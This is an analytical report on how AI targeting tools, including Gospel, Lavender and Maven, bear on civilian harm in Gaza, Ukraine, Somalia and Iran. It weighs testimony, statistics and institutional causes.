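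A fast channel also helps only if governments use it. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on standard emergency messages about nuclear incidents. The text appears in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Yet the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the November 1979 false alarm from the press or from his own intelligence. He sent his complaint through the Soviet ambassador five days after the event. A senior State Department adviser privately called the American reply "snotty".

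Software for estimating collateral damage is another case in which faster calculation can protect civilians. It combines the type of weapon with the building's strength, the population density and people's known routines. Planners can then compare a large bomb with a small one, or noon with midnight, and choose the option with the lowest expected harm. Doing this by hand for every target would take much longer. Human Rights Watch found that planned strikes in 2003 caused few civilian casualties. This is consistent with the software having helped, though many of the targets were government buildings that people had left before the bombing began.

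Safer weapons and better estimates can also lead a force to attack more. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told Khan that the United States had used its precise missiles to "make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", including attacks in city streets, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky fear the same effect from AI, but Lewis was describing a war fought mostly without it. His account is one adviser's judgement, not a measurement, though he had studied the military's casualty records.

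### What a handful of cases can establish

These episodes are good evidence that a state can lose its chance to negotiate because its neighbour's army is about to catch up. Officers can find a computer error in under six minutes, a crew can ignore correct data, and analysts can watch a man for eight hours without understanding what he is doing. Several of these episodes are evidence against the claim that speed always destroys restraint, or the claim that a human in the chain of command always preserves it.

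Historical cases are a poor guide to how often fast military decisions go wrong, because historians did not pick them at random. People study the *Vincennes* because it shot down an airliner, and they don't write books about the many civilian aircraft that other Aegis crews correctly left alone. The record of nuclear false alarms is biased the other way. An alarm that had started a nuclear war might have left few records and few people to study them, so the surviving cases are bound to look reassuring.

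The Senate figures include too few threat assessment conferences to establish that the risk of escalation was low. None of the four went on to a missile attack conference. If each had the same probability *p* of doing so, the chance that none did would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 53 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the four good outcomes are therefore compatible with a risk of roughly one in two. Counting all 147 possible threats lowers the upper limit to about 2 per cent, but this treats a brief puzzle over a satellite reading as equal to a display full of missiles.

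These cases also cannot isolate the effect of speed. The governments of 1914 had different aims as well as different mobilisation speeds, and the crew of the *Vincennes* was in a battle, which could also have affected its decision.

AI decision support also differs in kind from these technologies. Trains carried soldiers, satellites detected heat and the hotline carried messages, but people still interpreted the information and decided what to do. Aegis came closer to AI decision support, because its displays organised the information for a crew that had to act on it. A system that recommends a target does more of the interpretation before anyone sees the result. The officers of 1979, who could check one display against another set of sensors, may therefore be a better model for its users than Petrov, who had to rely largely on a hunch.

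## AI targeting in Gaza and Ukraine

Israel used target-recommendation software on a large scale in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the evidence comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Ukraine has also used software to speed up its attacks, but under very different conditions.

### What the Israeli systems do

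The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests places to strike. Analysts use it to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other military sites, according to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging over buried rockets. A former officer said that the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst had to vet each suggestion before a senior officer added it to the "target bank", the army's list of places and people to strike.

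Lavender gives each person a score for how likely he is to belong to Hamas or to Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing addresses and phone numbers can raise the score. Each sign is weak evidence on its own, because relatives share group chats and families who flee bombing also change addresses.

A system called "Where's Daddy?" helped the army decide when to strike. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 Magazine article that revealed both systems, reports that the system tracked marked men so that the air force could bomb them once they had entered their family homes. Officers told Abraham that people were easier to find at home. Even when such a system locates a man correctly, it can make the attack far more dangerous for his children.

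Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff who had promoted these tools, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. That rise is even steeper than in Shereshevsky's illustration.

### The dispute over review times

Abraham's article relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One reported usually spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just long enough to check that the person was male. The officers also knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynet, the army got this figure by checking a random sample before it approved extensive use of the system.

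If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. This figure doesn't measure wrongful deaths, because being marked did not necessarily mean being attacked. The figure also depends on what the army counted as a correct answer.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject this account in a statement last updated in October 2026. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and say that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. Their rules require an analyst to examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target and a commander to decide on the strike. The IDF also deny that AI selects targets autonomously. But Abraham's main charge was that people approved the software's suggestions almost automatically, and rules requiring careful review don't show that it took place.

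The argument resumed in 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous testimonies, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the army denied that it let AI select targets, ignored the results of strikes or approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. The army also said that some witnesses were not fully qualified to testify, according to Shapiro (2026) in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*. Abraham worked on both the film and the 2024 article, so the film does not independently confirm the article.

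Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept, and they cite Dwoskin's investigation, which found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. But Dwoskin also supports part of Abraham's account. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. The army reduced this to one when the war began, and a soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at times the only check required was that the target was male.

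Verification practice most likely varied between units. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that verification differed from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, being listed in Lavender was enough. The army told the Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

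A staff shortage may not explain the shortest reviews. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre. If 50 of them were reviewing Lavender's names at any given moment, and the 37,000 names arrived evenly over 30 days, they could have spent almost an hour on each. The real workload was surely less even, and staff had to find people again each time they moved. Still, if some reviews lasted 20 seconds, the more likely reasons are sudden surges of names or superiors who wanted quick approvals.

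### Permissive rules

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, Israeli army leaders issued an order changing the rules for strikes. According to Kingsley, it allowed mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Accounts of the limits before and after the order, such as Nordot's summary of the figures from Abraham's sources, differ in detail but agree on the direction of change.

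| Period | Target | Civilian deaths accepted per strike | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 war | Senior militant | 1 | A former IDF legal adviser, in Dwoskin |
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Various | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Any fighter | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| Early in the war | Junior militant | 15 or 20 | Nordot |
| Early in the war | Hamas commander | As many as 100 | Nordot |
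| On a few occasions | Hamas leader | More than 100 | Kingsley |
| From November 2023 | Low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat | Half the earlier limit | Kingsley |

A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described it as a precautionary cap, and the army removed it two days later. The army's denial in 2026 concerned 500 deaths in a single strike, so it does not contradict the account of a daily limit.

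Two attacks on the same man show what the new rules could mean. In August 2014 the army targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, at his home. Officers telephoned two neighbours to warn them, and the air force dropped a small projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, after the army had made such warnings optional, an aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house where he was visiting his siblings. The bomb killed him and 20 of his relatives, including a two-month-old baby.

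Israel had known who al-Najjar was for at least nine years, so a mistake by Lavender cannot explain those deaths. Software may have helped locate him that evening, but people decided to give no warning and to use such a large bomb. The army says all its methods followed the law and that the scale of the Hamas attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected which precautions were feasible.

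### Pace

The air force struck much of its pre-war target bank within days. Five officers told the Times that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Officers could learn who was in a building by tracing the phones of its known residents, but this could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that staff often lacked the time or resources for such close surveillance, especially when looking for low-ranking militants.

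The high volume of strikes also left officers with outdated information. Eight officers described gaps of several hours between the estimate of civilian risk and the attack. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. In this case the army found targets faster than it could strike them, and the delay gave the man time to leave.

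The pace also used up equipment. Two officers said that by November the air force was running short of the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. Pilots therefore dropped more unguided bombs, which would have made strikes less accurate even if every target had been correct.

Sources disagree on whether the speed also had benefits. The IDF told Dwoskin that the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage. Blaise Misztal, of an American organisation that supports military cooperation with Israel, argued that finding enemy forces faster would shorten wars and reduce casualties. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who wants Western armies to adopt AI, called AI a game-changer for pace but doubted that it was one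 for quality.

### System error

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Such errors could matter greatly when estimating how many civilians were in a building.

The Israeli army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used signals from phone masts to estimate how many people had left each one. Officers usually assumed that the residents of a building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If 40 people lived in a building before the war and three-quarters of the phones in its sector have disappeared, the estimate is that 10 people remain. But if half of the missing phones have only run out of power, 25 residents are still there, and if two displaced families of six have moved in, the building holds 37 people. With a limit of 20 civilian deaths, an officer who trusts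 the estimate can approve a strike that the limit would forbid if the real number were known.

Dwoskin describes one unit's version of this method, in which a display turned green if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. The display would turn green for the imaginary building. A soldier in the unit was stunned by how simple the analysis was, and said that without AI the army might have phoned people to see if they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

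The calculation is simple division, so staff could have made the same mistake by hand. American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts in November 2023 that the estimates were badly wrong. The Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so it had almost no way to measure the model's error.

An army that approves a target list knowing that one in ten of its marked targets is wrong has decided to accept that share of mistakes. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

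### Which cause the record can isolate

The evidence is strongest for permissive rules. The Times verified the orders, which are dated and timed, with officers, and the IDF acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October. The evidence on pace is weaker, with plenty of testimony that officers skipped checks but no count of the strikes that went wrong as a result. The evidence on system error is weakest, because the main figure comes from one sample and the army seldom investigated afterwards.

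The rules on bystander deaths could also have mattered more than the software's error rate. If 100 strikes on suspected junior militants included ten on men who were really civilians, and every strike also killed five bystanders, 510 civilians would die. Perfect software would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of them. A rule that limited bystander deaths to one per strike would save 400, even if the software made just as many mistakes.

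The causes also reinforced one another. The decision to attack low-ranking fighters meant finding tens of thousands of names, which analysts could not have done quickly without software. The long lists then left less time to catch the software's mistakes.

After November 2023, the Israeli army tightened some rules and began to conserve ammunition. According to Gaza's health ministry, whose figures include fighters and which Israel disputes, more than 15,000 people died in the first two months of the war and more than 30,000 in roughly the following year. By these figures, the monthly toll fell by about two-thirds while the army still had its targeting software, which is good evidence that the software alone did not determine the rate of killing. It is unclear whether the stricter rules or the slower pace caused the decline, because both changed at about the same time, and the army may also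 have had fewer targets left.

### Fast targeting in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known systems help soldiers share information and direct artillery. Delta is a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground. Gun crews use Kropyva, a tablet app, to plot positions and calculate their aim. GIS Arta helps choose which nearby gun should fire at a reported target. Kahn and colleagues class all three as AI decision-support systems, though much of the time they save probably comes from replacing radio calls and paper maps.

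Suppose a Ukrainian drone operator spots a Russian howitzer in a tree line and marks it on the map. The nearest battery receives the coordinates within moments and fires before the howitzer moves. The time pressure is largely inherent, because a howitzer that escapes can shell Ukrainian troops or a town an hour later. The operator can also see that the target is a howitzer. An analyst in Gaza deciding whether a man at home with his family belonged to Hamas faced a harder question, with more civilians nearby.

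Ammunition is another difference, since a battery short of shells can't fire at every target it receives. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. Ukraine is also fighting mostly on its own territory and hopes to govern the occupied towns again, which gives it a political reason to spare the people living there.

These are reasons to expect faster targeting to kill fewer civilians per strike at the Ukrainian front than in Gaza, but they are not measurements. They apply less to Ukrainian attacks on occupied cities or inside Russia, where many civilians may live near a target.

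Russia's use of drones shows how much harm an army can do while a person watches the target. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* reports that Russian forces have used drones to attack Ukrainian civilians directly. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, were the war's leading cause of civilian casualties for several months in 2025. More time to look would not protect civilians from a pilot ordered to kill them. Civilian casualties have since risen. According to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026), United Nations monitors estimated that 437 civilians were killed and 2,610 injured in July 2026, the highest monthly toll since May 2022.

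### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. No pilot was guiding it, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. These sources believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station and then pick out its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

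According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group was sending radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so experts could see its stored terrain images and code that they said showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise.

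The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone following fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mostly on the code, which Ukrainian officials described. The Times photographed computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed their model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

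Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Killings by autonomous drones have been reported before. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's confirmation that ten of its drones had killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ukraine has also tested drones in Crimea that choose their own targets, with no reported deaths.

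Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, even though the three people who died were not the target. The legal objection is sound if the drone attacked propane tanks that nobody had established were serving Ukrainian forces, since military and household tanks look the same.

But the strike is weak evidence about the effects of hurried decisions. People chose the petrol station before launch, presumably with time to think, and the deaths followed a crash, not a mistaken identification. A pilot might have noticed people running and turned away, or might have hit the same wall. Autonomy also appeals to armies for reasons other than speed, such as removing the need for pilots, who have become prime targets in this war. Some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone that can examine its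 target before striking may be safer than a shell that cannot.

### Patterns across six conflicts

McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) also examined Gaza and Ukraine in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. They looked for recurring patterns of civilian harm, and the reasons for them, in these and four other places where the council helps displaced people: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iran, Lebanon and Sudan.

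They found that armed forces were carrying out more strikes, faster, with less rigorous vetting and against a wider range of targets. They write that AI produces targets faster than people can validate them. Drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the six places, and more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have them.

All six places in the review have severe displacement, and it did not include wars in which an army used similar software and harmed few civilians. The review can therefore identify a pattern that deserves attention, but it cannot estimate how many deaths faster targeting caused.

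McAvoy and colleagues also give many reasons for the harm that have little to do with software. Armed forces used heavy explosives in populated areas, besieged towns, and struck the same place twice, which killed rescuers. Some classed civilian property as military because it helped sustain the enemy's war effort. In many cases, they write, the civilian population was the target. Slower targeting would do little to protect people who are under siege or whom an army intends to kill.

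### Technology and intent

Two days into the war in Gaza, Herzi Halevi, then Israel's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that there were not that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

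Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the Israeli army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

The exchange is good evidence that the demand for destruction came before the supply of targets. It is weaker evidence for Ben Daniel's claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, because a prime minister who did not care about targets might have ordered the bombing anyway. But Halevi's answer suggests that the need for approved targets did limit the bombing in those first days. Software that supplies enough targets removes that limit, even if the rule requiring them stays in place.

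Israel had already used the Gospel in an 11-day war against Hamas in 2021. The army used data science to hit 450 targets, about 40 a day, compared with about 430 a day in the first weeks of the 2023 war. The software had probably improved in between, and the two wars differed in many other ways. But having the Gospel did not lead Israel to fight in 2021 as it did in 2023, when its leaders believed the country's existence was at stake.

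Russian pilots have deliberately killed civilians without needing software to choose them, while Ukrainian gunners use fast software mostly against an army in the field. An army's aims and orders therefore seem to explain more of the difference between these campaigns than its software does. Software matters most when the orders change. Before 7 October 2023, most low-ranking Hamas fighters were safe at home because the Israeli army had not made them a priority and could not easily have found them all. The order issued that afternoon made them a priority, and the army already had tools that could make it easy to find them all.

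## AI targeting by the United States, from Somalia to Iran

The United States began using AI to find targets in December 2017, almost six years before the war in Gaza, and used it on a much larger scale when it attacked Iran in February 2026. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, has compared strikes in Somalia before and after the software arrived. In Iran, American missiles hit a girls' school on the first morning of the war. Officials, journalists and lawyers have offered several explanations for the strike, including haste.

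### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its original task as finding possible militant hideouts in the Middle East. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests about the work, and the data company Palantir took its place, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

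Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications in one display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. With Maven they can select a target, see which unit is best placed to attack it, and choose the munitions and the direction of attack. In late 2024 the military added Anthropic's language model, Claude. Users could then ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get a new list minutes after an attack. Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred the company and recruited OpenAI and others.

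In Kahn and colleagues' comparison, 20 people using AI matched a 2003 staff of more than 2,000, which implies a hundredfold gain per person. An army can use this gain to process more targets or to check each one for longer. The comparison covers only staff size, so it doesn't show whether the 20 caught as many mistakes as the 2,000.

An American raid in Syria in October 2019 provides an early example of machine detection finding something people had missed. Special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most American surveillance was focused on it. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

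The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish whether the people in it were dangerous. The commander probably had little time to find out with troops so close by. The three men would have got home if nobody had noticed the vehicle, but the same detection might have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had been full of armed reinforcements.

### Somalia before and after Maven

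Maven also reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017, the date given in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi, working with Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives these figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

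| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. On that basis, the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

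The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about 9, to one in five of 153, or about 31. If the true risk had been the same in all four years, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time.

Looser rules for American strikes are a strong rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", as The Intercept (2019) reported. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that American forces had previously needed near certainty that no civilians were present and that none would be harmed, but after the change needed only reasonable certainty.

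A looser standard should produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike, which is what Airwars found. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before. That year ended in January 2018, so most of the increase came before Maven could have had any effect. The count combines the two countries, so it doesn't show how much strikes rose in Somalia alone.

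The timing also blurs the Airwars comparison, because about nine of the 24 months in its "before" period already fell under the looser standard. A better test would divide the record into three periods: the strict standard without Maven until March 2017, the looser standard without Maven from March to December, and the looser standard with Maven after that. If deaths per strike jumped in the middle period and then stayed level, the change of rules would be the likelier cause. A second jump after December 2017 would point towards the software, although the middle period is short and may include too few strikes to distinguish the two causes.

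Later figures suggest that presidents influenced the number of strikes more than software did. American forces carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019, under Trump, but 51 in the four years of Joe Biden's presidency, according to Common Dreams. If the military kept using Maven there under Biden, the software did not lead to frequent strikes.

The death counts are also uncertain. When The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) appeared, Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military's Africa Command acknowledged two. Airwars' minimum has also changed. Common Dreams puts it at 92 deaths since 2007, fewer than the 104 that the new study counts in four years. Airwars may have added cases or changed how it counts them. Better local reporting of deaths after 2017 may also account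 for some of the rise.

Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also acknowledges that measuring the effect of AI on civilian harm is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven could even have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, and the totals would not show it.

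### The pace of the war on Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli air strikes. Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

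American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in Iran in the first days and more than 13,000 in the first 38, an average of about 340 a day. Israel hit about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks in Gaza, which is thousands of times smaller than Iran. A strike in Iran was therefore much less likely to land near a crowded block of flats, which is one reason why the number of targets hit per day is a poor guide to the number of civilians killed.

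The White House said that all 13,000 targets were legitimate. They included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. American officials valued the speed because it kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. That is a serious military argument, but it also gives commanders a reason to keep striking for as long as the software can supply targets, which is what worries Shany and Shereshevsky.

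Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told the Senate that the school strike was the only civilian casualty incident he was aware of in more than 13,600 strikes. The Miami Herald noted that investigations by human rights groups and news organisations contradicted this. One incident in 13,600 strikes would be far below the rate of reports Airwars found in Somalia, where about one in seven alleged strikes in the two years before Maven arrived had reports of civilian casualties.

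Strikes on isolated military sites should harm fewer people, but the official count can also be low because few people are recording the harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon removed key members of its civilian-protection staff, gave up a database of records and built an AI assistant to speed up the work.

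### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had been online for years, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

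The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, kept listing the building as part of the base. Its central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but they used seven-year-old images and nobody updated the entry.

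A change in war aims may have made such errors more dangerous. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Trump made the navy a main target of the campaign, so planners had to draw on a part of the database that analysts had probably paid less attention to.

By then the Pentagon had also lost many of the people who worked to reduce civilian harm. Crootof recounts that it hired about 166 people for this work and created new institutions after a plan issued in August 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. ProPublica spoke to Bryant, a targeting specialist and former senior adviser who had worked in the programme just over a year before the strike.

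Human Rights Watch (2026) lists safeguards that American forces had added in recent years, such as using several intelligence sources and having teams advise on the civilian environment. A team asked to describe the civilians around the Minab base would have had an obvious reason to check what was next to it.

In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, which cites the Washington Post on the growing burden of review, says it is unclear whether the school was among them. Officials had been preparing targets in Iran for several years, so the building may have been on a list since its time as a naval facility.

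The most important reports about time pressure concern the last step. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software about outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and staff needed to vet it again. The officers added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did this for "expediency", to avoid delaying the lists at the start of the war.

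American doctrine also includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it was inconceivable that a commander would skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

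### The strike and the unpublished investigation

The missiles struck during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45. Just Security describes three impacts in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports two missiles.

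Death counts also differ. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In a letter to Hegseth and Cooper, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July, senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, about 120 of them children. They wrote that this would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

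Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment and concluded that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, the DIA would normally examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. CENTCOM had also restricted access to interviews with the personnel involved, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. One official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could have.

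An armed force can correct its methods only as quickly as it learns what went wrong. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". American forces struck an average of 340 targets a day, or about 2,400 more each week after that. If some planners were not told the cause, some of those targets may have been chosen from equally old entries. CENTCOM may have warned its planners privately, but one source complained that it had blocked anyone from looking into the investigation.

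The investigators submitted their findings in April. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither published the findings nor directly accepted blame. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays this from Bloomberg, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not published it, so the public knows its contents only through leaks.

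Lawyers disagree about how serious the violation was. Just Security argues that officers who failed to check such old data broke the duty to verify a target, but that an honest mistake would not be a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent. It considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The warnings that CNN reported strengthen the case against senior officers, but they were about the age of the intelligence in general. There is no public evidence that anyone told these officers the building was a school.

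### Human error, institutional failure or reliance on AI

Officials first blamed "human error in wartime", a phrase Klare quotes, and told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. The database entry was already wrong before Project Maven existed, which supports their explanation. American planners also made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after using an outdated map.

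"Human error" covers both an analyst who forgets to update a record and a commander who strikes knowing that the records are old. The commander has accepted a risk on behalf of the people living near the targets.

Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution, arguing that whether AI was involved matters less than the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets and its dismantling of its own safeguards. Crootof cites researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could have produced both improvements, but the correlation is evidence against the idea that checking targets carefully must make a force less successful.

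The cuts under Hegseth cannot explain the whole failure, because the entry was already wrong while the civilian-harm programme existed and nobody in the programme corrected it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who used to run Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for the jobs. By his account, the failure was institutional and began before the present administration. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

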